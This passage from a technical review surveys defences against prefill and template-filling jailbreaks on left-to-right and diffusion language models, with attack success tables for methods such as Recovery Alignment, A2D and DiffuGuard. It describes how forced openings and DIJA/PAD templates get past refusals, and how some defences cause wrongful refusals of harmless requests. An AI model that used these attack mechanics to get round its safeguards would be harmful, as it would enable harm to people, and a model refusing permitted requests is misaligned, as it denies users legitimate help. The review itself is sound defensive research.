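| Header and short continuation | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Header and probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

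The probe stayed close to 100% on every open model tested, with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. The short continuation works only if the model tends to refuse, and it did worse on a DeepSeek model with weaker refusal training. On Claude Sonnet 4, a 100-token prefill cut refusals below 25%, and reinserting the header restored them to above 95%, even with 500 tokens fixed. Do found that only 8.3% of prefills succeeded against the same model, but his prefills were different, and an answer without a refusal phrase is not always harmful.

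On XSTest, the short continuation wrongly stopped 6.2% of answers, and the probe wrongly stopped 0.4%. Each probe check takes about 25 milliseconds, regardless of the answer's length. Some harmful text can still reach the user before a check stops the answer.

The J-Anchor defence of Yang and colleagues also leaves the weights alone, but it changes activations instead of interrupting the answer. The software measures the harm and refusal signals at the original header, in standard deviations above the average for harmless requests. If neither signal is high enough, it does nothing. Otherwise it sets a target for the refusal signal,

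target = ρ · max(refusal signal at the header, harm signal at the header)

where ρ is a constant, and pushes the signal back up when it falls too low during the prefill or the answer. In a left-to-right model, a prefill cannot change this target, because the header comes before it. An attacker who also disguises the request might lower the target, since Chua and colleagues found that attacks such as PAIR suppress the harm signal at the end of the prompt.

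### Examples in the prompt

Another defence, which needs no further training, is to put examples of good behaviour in the prompt. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of example against six-token prefills in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*. Plain examples showed a harmful question followed by a refusal. Turning examples showed an answer that began to comply, then switched to a refusal with a word such as "however". The table gives attack success rates, as scored by a trained judge, on AdvBench and on SorryBench, another collection of unsafe requests.

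| Model and benchmark | No examples | Plain refusals | Turning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, AdvBench | 92.5% | 93.7% | 15.0% |
| Vicuna-7B, SorryBench | 68.2% | 67.3% | 62.9% |
| Falcon-11B, AdvBench | 94.2% | 63.7% | 0.4% |
| Falcon-11B, SorryBench | 82.7% | 72.4% | 26.4% |
| Mistral-7B, AdvBench | 95.4% | 93.3% | 63.1% |
| Mistral-7B, SorryBench | 74.7% | 78.0% | 71.6% |

Examples of plain refusals often failed because they show the model how to begin an answer, and the attacker has already written the beginning. Turning examples, which have the same structure as Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, worked much better than plain refusals on AdvBench, but much of that benefit disappeared on SorryBench. Xue and colleagues think the method's success depends on how closely the examples resemble the request.

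Turning examples also made most of the models refuse many harmless requests, and larger models did no better. Even with the examples, combining the prefill with instructions to play a role or never refuse, for instance, raised attack success on Vicuna-7B from 10% to between 72% and 78% on a small benchmark. Anyone who runs the model locally can also delete the examples.

### Deciding before the reply

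Because the start of an answer has the most influence, *ShallowDefend* trains the model to make an explicit decision there. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a label such as "comply" or "refuse", then its reply. The reinforcement learning reward is 1 if the label matches the known nature of the conversation and the reply is not empty, and 0 otherwise, so no judge has to read the reply.

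The researchers designed the method for attacks spread over several user messages. Across five benchmarks of such attacks, the share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% on Qwen3-8B. Wrongful refusals on XSTest also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% on Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% on Qwen.

They also fixed parts of the output in 104 conversations. When they forced the label "comply", the untrained models usually gave harmful replies but the trained models remained much safer, so the label alone did not determine the reply.

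In another test, the researchers forced the label "refuse" and then fixed the first tokens of a harmful reply after it. A few tokens removed most of the untrained models' protection. The trained Llama model resisted short stretches of harmful text, but its protection gradually weakened as the text grew. With longer text, the trained Qwen model did little better than the untrained one. The researchers did not test a forced "comply" label followed by harmful text, which would be the more natural attack.

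Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler method in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*. They set the first token of every answer to one that usually begins the model's refusals. None of the eight attacks they tested used a prefill, and an attacker who controls the opening can replace that token.

### Recovering from flawed reasoning

An attacker can also insert text into a reasoning model's reasoning, and harmful reasoning can lead the model to a harmful answer. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) took the first 200 words of a weaker model's reasoning on StrongREJECT requests and had other models continue it. For one 32-billion-parameter model, the share of safe answers fell from 72% to 35%. Starting with a safer model's reasoning usually raised the share of safe answers.

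They used this weakness in training. For half of the harmful requests, they started the model's reasoning with up to 500 words of unsafe reasoning from another model. They did the same for harmless requests that sound harmful, but with overcautious reasoning. The model wrote the rest, and only its own tokens counted in training. For each prompt, the model wrote a group of answers, and the training signal for answer i was

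A_i = (R_i − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Suppose one of four answers recovers from unsafe reasoning and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The answer that recovers then receives a training signal of about 1.73, and the others receive about −0.58. This gives the model practice in recovering, which ordinary reinforcement learning rarely provides.

The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason. Both trained versions used the same requests.

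| Test | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to plain StrongREJECT requests | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| Safe answers after supplied unsafe reasoning | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Helpfulness score on XSTest | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |

Unlike most of the other methods, this training improved safety without increasing wrongful refusals, probably because it also taught the model to recover from overcautious reasoning. Math scores did not fall.

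When Peng and colleagues supplied unsafe reasoning for every harmful request, the model became worse at starting safe reasoning by itself. Supplying safe reasoning was worse than supplying none, because the model could earn the reward by following it. Starting with 700 words of unsafe reasoning also worked less well than starting with 500.

When the researchers replaced the trained model's entire reasoning, 98.1% of its answers were safe, compared with 70.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. When they inserted the same unsafe reasoning three times, each time telling the model to start again, 97.4% of its answers were safe.

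In all of these tests, however, the model could choose the first words of its final answer. Brůna and colleagues found that some models refused after harmful reasoning but complied when the attacker also fixed the answer's opening. Peng and colleagues also judged only the final answers, so the tests do not show whether the reasoning contained harmful instructions.

*AdvChain* (2025) uses supervised fine-tuning for the same purpose. Its training data contains flawed reasoning that later steps correct. The researchers argue that training only on flawless reasoning leaves a model unable to stop a small early error from growing.

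### Longer, differently worded and later text

Methods that retrain the model to refuse partway through an answer work much less well when the harmful text is longer. Recovery training lost much of its effect at 500 tokens, and the protection in *ShallowDefend* also faded with length. Reinserting the header works better because the model always begins a new turn, however much harmful text comes before it.

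There is less evidence about openings with different wording. Peng and colleagues tested with reasoning from a different model than the one used in training. A Qwen model trained on unsafe reasoning from a Llama model stayed just as safe. The prompt examples, however, did much worse on a different set of requests. None of these studies reports a test with openings as varied as FAR.AI's 23 kinds, which differed greatly in how well they worked.

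How well a method works also depends on the model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that was aimed at prompt attacks but also reduced the average success rate of prefills on five models from 49.6% to 21.7%. On three of the models, the rate was at most 5.5% and stayed stable as the prefill grew from 5 to 25 tokens, but on Llama3-8B it remained between 83.5% and 87.5%. Tests on one or two models are therefore weak evidence of how a method will work on others.

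When an attacker fixed harmful text after the start of a refusal, the best result came from a model that Lyu and colleagues had trained specifically to return to its refusal. The forced-label test in *ShallowDefend* suggests that a model without such training can lose its protection even after it has recorded a decision to refuse.

### Why open models remained vulnerable in 2026

Struppek and colleagues found that prefills worked against all the major open-weight model families they tested, almost two years after Qi and colleagues published recovery examples. They say researchers had given prefill attacks comparatively little attention. Their results cannot show whether developers had used recovery training, or how much.

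Some of the most effective remedies are not built into the model's weights. A company can reinsert headers or adjust activations on its own servers, but someone who runs the model at home can skip those steps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit for Any-Depth Alignment. Recovery training does change the weights, but fine-tuning on harmless data can undo it, and some versions make the model refuse many requests it should answer. Developers may be reluctant to accept these mistaken refusals when determined users can remove the model's safeguards anyway.

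FAR.AI's test is also much harder to pass than most of the tests behind these remedies, because it allows up to 115 attempts per request. Even if each attempt had only a 2.8% chance of success, the rate Qi and colleagues reached with five fixed tokens, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of 115 independent attempts succeeded. A model with recovery training could therefore still look very vulnerable in this test.

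## Training diffusion models to refuse from partly filled answers

Recovery training teaches a left-to-right model to refuse after a harmful opening. A diffusion model needs broader protection, because an attacker can fix text anywhere in its answer. In 2025, three research groups proposed training methods to provide this protection. MOSA rewards refusals in the middle of the answer, Recovery Alignment starts training from answers that already contain harmful text, and A2D teaches the model to end a harmful answer at every blank.

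### Why more refusal training is not enough

Jeung and colleagues tested whether more training of the usual kind would make these methods unnecessary. For each of three diffusion models, they fine-tuned one copy to answer harmful requests with complete refusals and gave another copy preference training. The table shows attack success rates on 160 HarmBench requests.

| Model and extra training | Plain requests | Forced opening | DIJA template |
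|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, none | 14.6% | 69.6% | 82.9% |
| LLaDA, refusals | 5.0% | 65.8% | 79.6% |
| LLaDA, preference pairs | 2.5% | 9.0% | 45.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5, none | 12.7% | 67.7% | 82.7% |
| LLaDA-1.5, refusals | 7.1% | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| LLaDA-1.5, preference pairs | 11.0% | 57.3% | 72.5% |
| Dream, none | 0.2% | 64.0% | 84.4% |
| Dream, refusals | 0.0% | 34.4% | 85.4% |
| Dream, preference pairs | 0.0% | 12.7% | 68.1% |

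Extra refusal training cut LLaDA's harmful answers to plain requests by about two-thirds, but made little difference once an attacker had fixed part of the answer. On Dream, it halved the success of forced openings but did nothing against templates.

Training cut LLaDA's odds of giving a harmful answer to plain requests by a factor of about 3.2, but little of this improvement carried over to attacks that fix part of the answer. If fixed text multiplied the odds by the same amount before and after training, DIJA's success rate would have dropped to about 60% and that of forced openings to about 41%. The measured rates were 80% and 66%. The calculation is rough because it treats all requests as equally difficult, but it suggests that the model learned to refuse mainly when its answer was still blank.

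Preference training, which does use partly masked harmful answers, helped more, though the benefit varied widely. It reduced DIJA's success rate on LLaDA to 11.3% on AdvBench and 22.5% on JailbreakBench, but on LLaDA-1.5 DIJA still succeeded on 72.5% of HarmBench requests. Preference training also used different data and about three times as much computation per training step, so the objective may not explain all of its advantage.

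Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe. When Jeung and colleagues trained only on harmless answers, the rate of harmful answers to plain requests rose from 14.6% to 44.0% on LLaDA and from 0.2% to 31.5% on Dream.

### Rewarding refusals in the middle of the answer

Xie and colleagues developed MOSA (middle-token safety alignment) after concluding that the middle of a diffusion model's answer matters more for safety than its first tokens. They trained LLaDA on 3,000 harmful questions from SorryBench, using a set of short refusal sentences and a set of harmful sentences.

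For each question, the training procedure picks one sentence from each set. It then measures how probable the model makes each sentence at every possible place in a window from the 20th to the 60th token, and keeps the highest value. For a sentence s with n tokens,

score(s) = max over k of Σ log p(token s_j at position k + j − 1), summed over j from 1 to n

where k is the position at which the sentence starts. The reward is the difference between the two scores:

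reward = score(refusal sentence) − score(harmful sentence)

Suppose the refusal scores −20 in the position where it scores highest, and the harmful sentence scores −12. The reward is the first score minus the second, or −8. If training changes the scores to −4 and −21, the reward rises to 17. In the actual training, the reward levelled off at around 15 to 18. The usual penalty keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself.

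Every refusal sentence includes an end marker, so if an attacker gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the refusal in the middle should also end that answer early.

As a control, Xie and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded refusals at the start of the answer. They tested all versions with eight attacks, assuming an attacker who can only send prompts. With the StrongREJECT judge, these are the average success rates over the eight attacks:

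| Version of LLaDA | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 71% |
| Refusals rewarded at the start | 25% | 28% |
| Refusals rewarded in the middle (MOSA) | 7% | 7% |

Most of the improvement already appears in the control. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the training questions, which include requests disguised with 20 common jailbreak methods. Rewarding the middle tokens reduced the rate further. Some of that further reduction occurred because, when an attacked model began to comply and then produced the refusal in the middle, the rest of its answer became incoherent. This prevents harm, but it differs from recognising a harmful request and declining it.

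MOSA was weaker against attacks that hid the request in a metaphor or another complicated disguise. These attacks succeeded up to about 15% of the time. Xie and colleagues also redirected three attacks from the start of the answer to the middle, where they succeeded at most 5.1% of the time.

In these tests the attacker never fixed any tokens. Yamabe and Sakuma later tested MOSA against attacks that do fix tokens, and it helped much less. With four harmful tokens fixed at random positions, attack success on LLaDA fell from 44.0% to 24.0%, and DIJA's success rate fell only from 92.0% to 86.7%. They explain that MOSA still trains the model from a completely blank answer, so the model learns to put a refusal in the middle but gets no practice refusing when the answer already contains harmful text.

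### Learning to recover from harmful text

Yamabe and Sakuma designed Recovery Alignment to supply that practice. It uses requests and harmful answers from the BeaverTails dataset, and each training step has four parts:

1. The software copies a harmful answer into the answer space, then turns most of its tokens back into blanks. About t harmful tokens remain at random positions.
2. The model fills in the blanks with its ordinary denoising loop.
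3. A reward model scores the finished answer for safety and usefulness.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

If r_t is the partly filled harmful answer and r_T the finished one, the objective is to maximise the average of

R(q, r_T), where the model generates r_T from the request q and r_t

The reward model scores whatever the diffusion model writes, so nobody has to write a suitable refusal for each partly filled answer. Yamabe and Sakuma note that supervised training would need such refusals, which would be expensive to produce.

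The number of harmful tokens rises during training. At training step s out of S, it is

t = t_min + (s/S) · (t_max − t_min), rounded down

If the number of harmful tokens rose from 0 to 32 over 2,500 steps, for example, the model would face 8 at step 625 and 16 at step 1,250. Using the maximum from the beginning did not protect the model adequately, and choosing the number at random worked less well than increasing it steadily. Raising the maximum made the model more resistant up to a point, but when it was too high, the model learned to earn rewards with meaningless answers.

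The most informative control used the same reinforcement learning but always started from a blank answer. The table compares attack success rates on LLaDA for every method Yamabe and Sakuma tested, using JailbreakBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. PAD is the template attack that fixes only a few connecting words.

| Extra training | No attack | 4 tokens fixed | 16 tokens fixed | 32 tokens fixed | PAD | DIJA |
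|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.0% | 88.7% | 96.7% | 67.3% | 92.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.3% | 42.7% | 87.7% | 96.3% | 66.3% | 91.7% |
| Preference training | 4.3% | 26.0% | 81.7% | 95.3% | 35.3% | 88.0% |
| MOSA | 0.0% | 24.0% | 79.7% | 94.7% | 32.3% | 86.7% |
| Reinforcement learning from a blank start | 1.7% | 22.0% | 76.7% | 92.3% | 40.7% | 82.3% |
| Recovery Alignment | 0.0% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 50.7% | 1.0% | 35.7% |

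The two reinforcement learning rows differ only in where training starts. DIJA succeeded 82.3% of the time after training from blanks and 35.7% after training from harmful text, which is strong evidence that a diffusion model needs practice with partly filled harmful answers. MOSA's results were close to those of reinforcement learning from blanks, as expected if the starting point matters more than where the refusal goes in the answer.

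Recovery Alignment almost eliminated successful PAD attacks but not successful DIJA attacks, possibly because the two leave gaps of different sizes. PAD leaves most of the answer blank, so the model has space for the kind of refusal it was trained to write. DIJA fixes longer pieces of text and leaves shorter gaps. Yamabe and Sakuma similarly say that fixing 32 tokens makes it practically impossible to write a safe answer that fits the context. The fixed words themselves may also affect the judge's score.

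The results on LLaDA-1.5 were almost the same, with DIJA succeeding 36.0% of the time. On MMaDA, Recovery Alignment reduced harmful answers to plain requests from 79.7% to 3.3%, but DIJA still succeeded 70.0% of the time. MMaDA evidently learned to refuse plain requests much more easily than it learned to recover from partly filled answers.

The training also helped against some attacks that only change the prompt. On LLaDA, it lowered PAIR's success rate from 44.3% to 10.0%, while training from blanks lowered it to 26.3%. Crescendo, which leads up to the harmful request over several messages, fell from 81.3% to 45.0%, compared with 71.3% after training from blanks. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that any harmful answer has to contain harmful tokens at some point, which gives the trained model another chance to recover. ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside another task such as completing code,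 still succeeded 72.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% after training from blanks.

### Ending a harmful answer at every blank

A2D, by Jeung and colleagues, trains the model to fill every blank in a harmful answer with the marker that normally ends an answer. Because one marker fits in any gap, this avoids the problem of fitting a refusal into a small one.

The sentence "The cat sleeps on the old red sofa" can stand in for a harmful answer. Suppose the training procedure hides four of its eight words. Ordinary training asks the model to restore the missing words, whereas A2D asks for an end marker, written here as END, in each of their places:

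| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to the model | The | □ | sleeps | on | □ | old | □ | □ |
| Ordinary target | | cat | | | the | | red | sofa |
| A2D target | | END | | | END | | END | END |

The loss is the usual one for a diffusion model, with the end marker as the correct token at every blank. If the model gives the marker a probability of 0.01 at each of the four blanks, the negative logarithms add up to about 18.4, compared with about 0.4 if the probability is 0.9. The procedure draws a new share of blanks each time, so the model trains on answers ranging from almost empty to almost complete.

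A model trained only this way might end every answer. Jeung and colleagues therefore also trained the model to restore the original words of safe answers to both harmless and harmful requests. They report 30,000 training examples in their main text but 3,021 in their detailed description, of which 1,733 are harmful answers and 1,288 are safe ones. They applied this training to models that could already refuse.

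In effect, the model learns to classify partly filled answers. Jeung and colleagues describe the result with two approximations:

p(END | context) ≈ P(harmful | context)

p(v | context) ≈ P(not harmful | context) · p_gen(v | context)

Here v is any other token and p_gen is the model's ordinary prediction. If the model estimates a 90% chance that a context is harmful, each such token keeps a tenth of its usual probability. These estimates depend on the training mix. More than half of the training examples were harmful answers, a far higher share than would occur in most products. This could make the model too quick to end an ambiguous but harmless answer.

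After A2D training, neither DIJA nor forced openings succeeded against Dream on any of the HarmBench requests used in the first table. On LLaDA, success rates fell to 1.3% for DIJA and 1.9% for forced openings, and on LLaDA-1.5 they fell to 3.5% and 3.8%. When the attacker supplied a harmful answer with only one sentence missing, the success rate was close to zero on all three models.

The protection also held in all five decoding orders that Jeung and colleagues tried, with DIJA succeeding at most 3.8% of the time on any of the three models. Order mattered more for attacks through the prompt. Against LLaDA trained with A2D, PAIR succeeded 22.5% of the time when the model wrote from left to right and 8.8% when it wrote from right to left.

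A2D was less effective against PAIR than against templates full of harmful text, plausibly because the training mainly links end markers to harmful content in the answer. A disguised request may produce text that looks harmless until late in the answer, or that never resembles the training examples.

### Why the end marker works, and what its probability reveals

Most of the protection comes from giving the model a fixed alternative to harmful text at every blank, rather than from the end marker itself. When Jeung and colleagues repeated the training on LLaDA with the marker replaced by an unused symbol, a very common word or a rarer word, DIJA still succeeded at most 3.1% of the time.

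The choice of token had a larger effect on general ability. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model scored 63.2% with the end marker, 60.5% with the unused symbol and about 55% to 56% with either word. Diffusion models already use end markers to fill the unused space after short answers, so writing many of them probably interferes less with what the model has learned.

The marker's probability also works as a warning signal. It is high from the first denoising step when a request is openly harmful, but if the request is disguised, it can start low and rise when harmful words appear. In one example, the model wrote the opening sentence that the attacker had asked for and then only end markers.

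Jeung and colleagues used this signal to stop generation early. If the marker's probability at the leftmost blank exceeds a threshold in the first step, the software gives no answer. On LLaDA-1.5, a threshold of 0.9 made refusals of AdvBench requests about six times as fast and wrongly stopped 1.6% of answers to the harmless questions in XSTest. A threshold of 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times as fast but caused somewhat more mistakes.

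An attacker might try to persuade the model not to end its answer. Jeung and colleagues added instructions to ReNeLLM's prompts that asked for the longest possible answer or told the model not to use the end marker. On LLaDA, the attack's success rate fell from 17.5% to 13.1% and 12.5%, respectively. These tests only changed the prompt, so they provide little evidence about attackers who control the software that generates the answer.

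The same idea can work in left-to-right models. In a small experiment, Jeung and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to write an end marker directly after a harmful opening. Before the training, forced openings succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen and 46.3% on Llama. Afterward, they never succeeded. PAIR's success rate hardly changed on Qwen, going from 11.9% to 11.3%, but fell from 42.5% to 29.4% on Llama.

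### Why the published rates do not rank the methods

A2D's 1.3% against DIJA, compared with Recovery Alignment's 35.7%, does not establish that A2D works better, because the first figure comes from HarmBench and the second from JailbreakBench. Jeung and colleagues also report 1.3% for A2D on JailbreakBench, but their test procedure differed from Yamabe and Sakuma's. For example, answers were up to 512 tokens long in the A2D tests and 128 in most of the Recovery Alignment tests.

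Differences between the two studies could have a large effect on their results. Both tested preference training on LLaDA, but DIJA succeeded on 22.5% of JailbreakBench requests in the A2D study and 88.0% in the Recovery Alignment study. The two groups trained their models differently, which could account for part of this gap, but the gap is too large to ignore when comparing the studies' own methods.

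How well a defence appears to work can depend on which judge scores the answers. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) tested a defence that acts during generation, using DIJA to attack Dream. HarmBench's classifier counted 33.3% of the attacks as successful, which makes the defence look useful, but Llama Guard rated 84.0% of the answers unsafe, which suggests that it largely failed.

Comparisons within each study are more reliable than comparisons across them. Recovery Alignment clearly outperformed MOSA and preference training with the same requests and judge, and A2D clearly outperformed refusal and preference training in its own tests. A2D may well be better than Recovery Alignment against templates, since an end marker can fit in places where a written refusal cannot. Confirming this would require giving both models the same templates and having one judge rate only the words the models add.

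### Effects on ordinary use

None of the three methods caused a large loss of general ability. With A2D, LLaDA's average score fell from 66.6% to 66.2% on general tests and from 41.4% to 40.6% in mathematics, but rose from 32.6% to 35.0% in coding. Dream's scores fell by 0.8 points on general tests and 1.3 in mathematics. Extra refusal training lowered Dream's mathematics score more, from 57.2% to 46.9%.

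Yamabe and Sakuma report that LLaDA's average over eleven benchmarks rose from 52.2% to 52.6% after Recovery Alignment, though some individual scores changed more. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose from 47.6% to 53.4%, while one coding score fell from 22.0% to 17.1%. MOSA reduced LLaDA's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 69.8% to 68.3% and its coding score from 32.8% to 30.4%.

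These benchmarks don't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful. This is a particular concern for Recovery Alignment because its objective uses only harmful requests, so it doesn't directly reward answering harmless ones.

Jeung and colleagues tested A2D on XSTest and found no wrongful refusals, while refusal training and preference training increased them. The result is surprisingly good, because at least some of the original models refuse XSTest's harmless questions. *The Tokens Strike Back* reports that a change to the decoding method reduced Dream's refusals of these questions by 35.4 percentage points, so Dream must have refused at least 35.4% of them before. The safe answers in A2D's training data may have removed such refusals. But silent refusals are also easy to miss, because a test that looks for refusal phrases would count an empty answer as compliance.

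A harder test used the 70 longest OR-Bench prompts that appear harmful but are safe. The table shows how many each model answered.

| Model | Original | Refusal training | Preference training | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 39 | 18 | 31 | 33 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 32 | 20 | 14 | 38 |
| Dream | 10 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

After A2D training, LLaDA answered six fewer of the 70 prompts than it had originally, LLaDA-1.5 answered six more and Dream answered one fewer. These differences are small enough to be chance. Refusal training did more damage, reducing LLaDA's answers by 21. Dream refused or failed to answer most of these prompts before any extra training, so the test can hardly show whether A2D made it worse.

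A silent refusal is also less helpful to a person with a legitimate question, who receives an empty or unfinished answer with no explanation. A company could detect the end markers and show a short explanation instead, but the model does not write one itself.

### When a refusal leaves no text behind

Silent refusals may also make a model less secure. In April 2026 Singh reported that an attack on the intermediate state of generation succeeded 89.9% of the time against A2D, compared with 76.1% against the undefended model.

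Singh attributes this reversal to the missing refusal text. When a diffusion model writes an apology, the apology becomes context for all its later predictions and makes further refusal words more likely. An attack then has to overcome that effect. End markers contain no apology and no statement that the request is harmful, so they may be easier to overcome.

This fits the tests by Wang and colleagues, in which a short fixed refusal made even base models safer. But those tests don't show that missing refusal text caused the higher success rate against A2D. For example, the additional fine-tuning could have made the model less likely to write refusals, because most of A2D's examples replace harmful text with end markers. A2D's training should also have made the model end its answer again when harmful text appeared, and the two success rates alone don't explain why it so often failed to.

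Running the same attack on a model trained with Recovery Alignment would help distinguish these explanations, because that model learns from partly filled harmful answers but can refuse in words. If it resisted much better than A2D, Singh's explanation would be more convincing. Developers could also train a model to write a short refusal wherever there is room and to use end markers only in gaps too small for one. MOSA's training sentences combine a written refusal with an end marker, though it does not train the model on answers that contain harmful text.

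## Checks during generation and monitors outside the model

Developers can also defend a model without changing its weights. Software can intervene while the model fills in its answer, or monitor the model from outside. These defences differ mainly in what they inspect: the tokens the model is about to commit, its activations, the request or the finished answer.

### Changing which tokens the model keeps

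Li and colleagues had found that disguised harmful requests succeed more often when a diffusion model keeps its most confident predictions than when it chooses more randomly, so their defence, DiffuGuard, adds some randomness to the choice. At step n of N, it ranks each prediction by

score = (1 − αₙ) · confidence + αₙ · R, with αₙ = α₀ · (1 − (n − 1)/(N − 1))

where R is a random number between 0 and 1. The starting weight α₀ is 0.3 for LLaDA and 0.7 for Dream, and αₙ falls to zero by the last step.

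Suppose the model must keep either a compliant word with a confidence of 0.9 or a refusal word at another position with a confidence of 0.6, but not both. With α at 0.3, it keeps the refusal word about 4.5% of the time. Halfway through generation, α has fallen to 0.15 and the model always keeps the compliant word. The randomness fades because it harms quality. Choosing entirely at random reduced LLaDA's score on school mathematics from 74.7% to 63.9%, while the fading version reduced it only to 71.7%.

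This change barely protects against fixed text. Used alone on LLaDA, it reduced DIJA's success rate only from 98.7% to 98.1%. This fits the earlier finding that DIJA works in every decoding order, since the attacker's words stay in place whichever blank the model fills first.

Refusal-Aware Early Commitment, which Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, tries to save refusal words that would otherwise fade before the model commits them. During the first eight denoising steps, the software examines the blanks among the first eight positions. For each blank, it adds up the probabilities of known refusal words and, separately, of ten words typical of compliance. It commits the most likely refusal word if three conditions hold for three steps in a row:

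- The refusal total is at least 0.00589 for LLaDA, or 0.00221 for Dream.
- The refusal total exceeds the compliance total by at least 0.001.
- At least one refusal word is among the ten most likely tokens.

The software adds at most two words per answer this way. It can add a refusal word even when refusal words are improbable. For example, it will do so if refusal words total 2% of the probability and the listed compliance words 1%, with the other 97% on different words.

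The method reduced DIJA's success rate on HarmBench from 40.5% to 34.0% for LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.8% for Dream. These starting rates are much lower than in other studies of DIJA, so the test was fairly mild. On JailbreakBench, the rate for LLaDA fell from 8% to 6%, a difference of two requests out of 100. Two people who rated the same answers found larger drops, from 14% to 7% and from 12% to 8%. The method also has nothing to act on when an attacker has already fixed the opening of the answer.

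Accuracy on mathematics and news classification changed by at most half a percentage point. Wang and colleagues did not test harmless requests that sound harmful, which such a low threshold could cause the model to refuse. They also report no timings, but the method should add little delay because it uses only probabilities that the model already computes.

### Rewriting an answer after an internal alarm

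DiffuGuard's other component does nearly all the work against fixed text. It compares the model's activations for the original request, h₁, with those for the request and the attacker's template together, h₂. Each is an average over all token positions. The comparison is

divergence = 1 − (h₁ · h₂) / (‖h₁‖ ‖h₂‖)

which is zero when the two averages point in the same direction. If the divergence reaches 0.1, the software waits until the model has finished the first block of its answer. It then turns 90% of the tokens the model wrote, chosen at random, back into blanks. The model refills them in eight extra steps and may not reuse the same token in the same position.

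The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench requests. "Reminder" means that Li and colleagues also used the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, to tell it to refuse harmful requests.

| Model and attack | No defence | Reminder only | DiffuGuard only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, PAD | 93.7% | 30.6% | 59.6% | 24.4% |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 98.7% | 97.5% | 51.9% | 39.0% |
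| LLaDA-1.5, PAD | 87.7% | 15.0% | 56.2% | 12.1% |
| LLaDA-1.5, DIJA | 97.9% | 97.3% | 51.5% | 19.0% |
| Dream, PAD | 99.2% | 98.7% | 31.2% | 37.3% |
| Dream, DIJA | 99.2% | 97.7% | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| MMaDA, PAD | 99.2% | 78.1% | 61.5% | 37.7% |
| MMaDA, DIJA | 98.9% | 98.3% | 53.9% | 39.2% |

The study's headline result is that average attack success fell from 47.9% to 14.7% across six kinds of attack and four models when DiffuGuard was combined with the reminder. DiffuGuard alone lowered it to 27.8%. Four of the six kinds of attack fix no text, and in four of the 24 combinations of model and attack the success rate was zero before any defence. For PAD and DIJA, the two kinds that do fix text, the average fell from 96.8% to about 47% with DiffuGuard alone and to 27.9% with both defences.

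Li and colleagues checked for false alarms with 500 harmless requests and found no significant effect, but none of these requests contained fixed text. The alarm responds to how much a template changes the model's activations, so a harmless form with blanks could also set it off. A false alarm would make the model rewrite most of its answer with its original word choices forbidden. Flagged answers take eight steps more than the usual 64, an increase of 12.5%. Li and colleagues describe the overall delay as negligible.

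The results depend heavily on the settings. Raising the alarm threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 brought DIJA's success rate on LLaDA back up to 96.2%. When attackers knew about the defence and adapted to it, PAD attacks succeeded up to 65.6% of the time on LLaDA and 84.6% on Dream, even with the reminder in place.

Other researchers also measured much smaller benefits. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, DiffuGuard reduced DIJA's success rate on LLaDA only from 85.5% to 76.5%, and the rate rose on Dream. Between 89% and 97% of the outputs for JailbreakBench requests were broken, which suggests that the defence was not working as intended. Differences in answer length, block size and decoding order may explain part of this, but a defence that works only under particular settings is less useful.

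The researchers behind *Adaptive Steering and Remasking*, which dates from May 2026, proposed an alternative that also rewrites part of the request. Their software first pushes the model's activations towards refusal during generation. It calculates two directions in advance: v_gate, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and v_steer, which separates refusals from compliant answers. At each step it averages the activations of the committed tokens, h, and computes

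push = strength · g · v_steer, where g = (h · v_gate − τ)/δ, limited to between 0 and 1

It adds the push only at blanks. The threshold τ is 7 for LLaDA. If δ were 2, a score of 6 would produce no push, a score of 8 would produce half the maximum push, and a score of 9 or more would produce the full push.

After LLaDA writes the first block of 32 tokens out of 128, a small classifier reads the model's activations. If the classifier estimates at least a 12% chance that the answer is unsafe, the software blanks out the block and 80% of the prompt's tokens. LLaDA then rewrites the block while the software continues to push it towards refusal.

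These are DIJA's success rates, averaged over two judges:

| Model | JailbreakBench, before and after | HarmBench, before and after | StrongREJECT, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 85.5%, 63.4% | 86.4%, 64.1% | 89.0%, 70.1% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 74.2%, 71.9% | 85.9%, 69.5% | 89.2%, 77.7% |
| Dream | 35.8%, 36.0% | 46.5%, 44.5% | 42.5%, 41.0% |

The method helped LLaDA moderately and Dream hardly at all. The averages for Dream also don't show how much the two judges disagreed. On JailbreakBench without a defence, Llama Guard 4 rated 64.3% of Dream's answers unsafe, while the other judge, which used the StrongREJECT instructions, rated only 7.3% unsafe.

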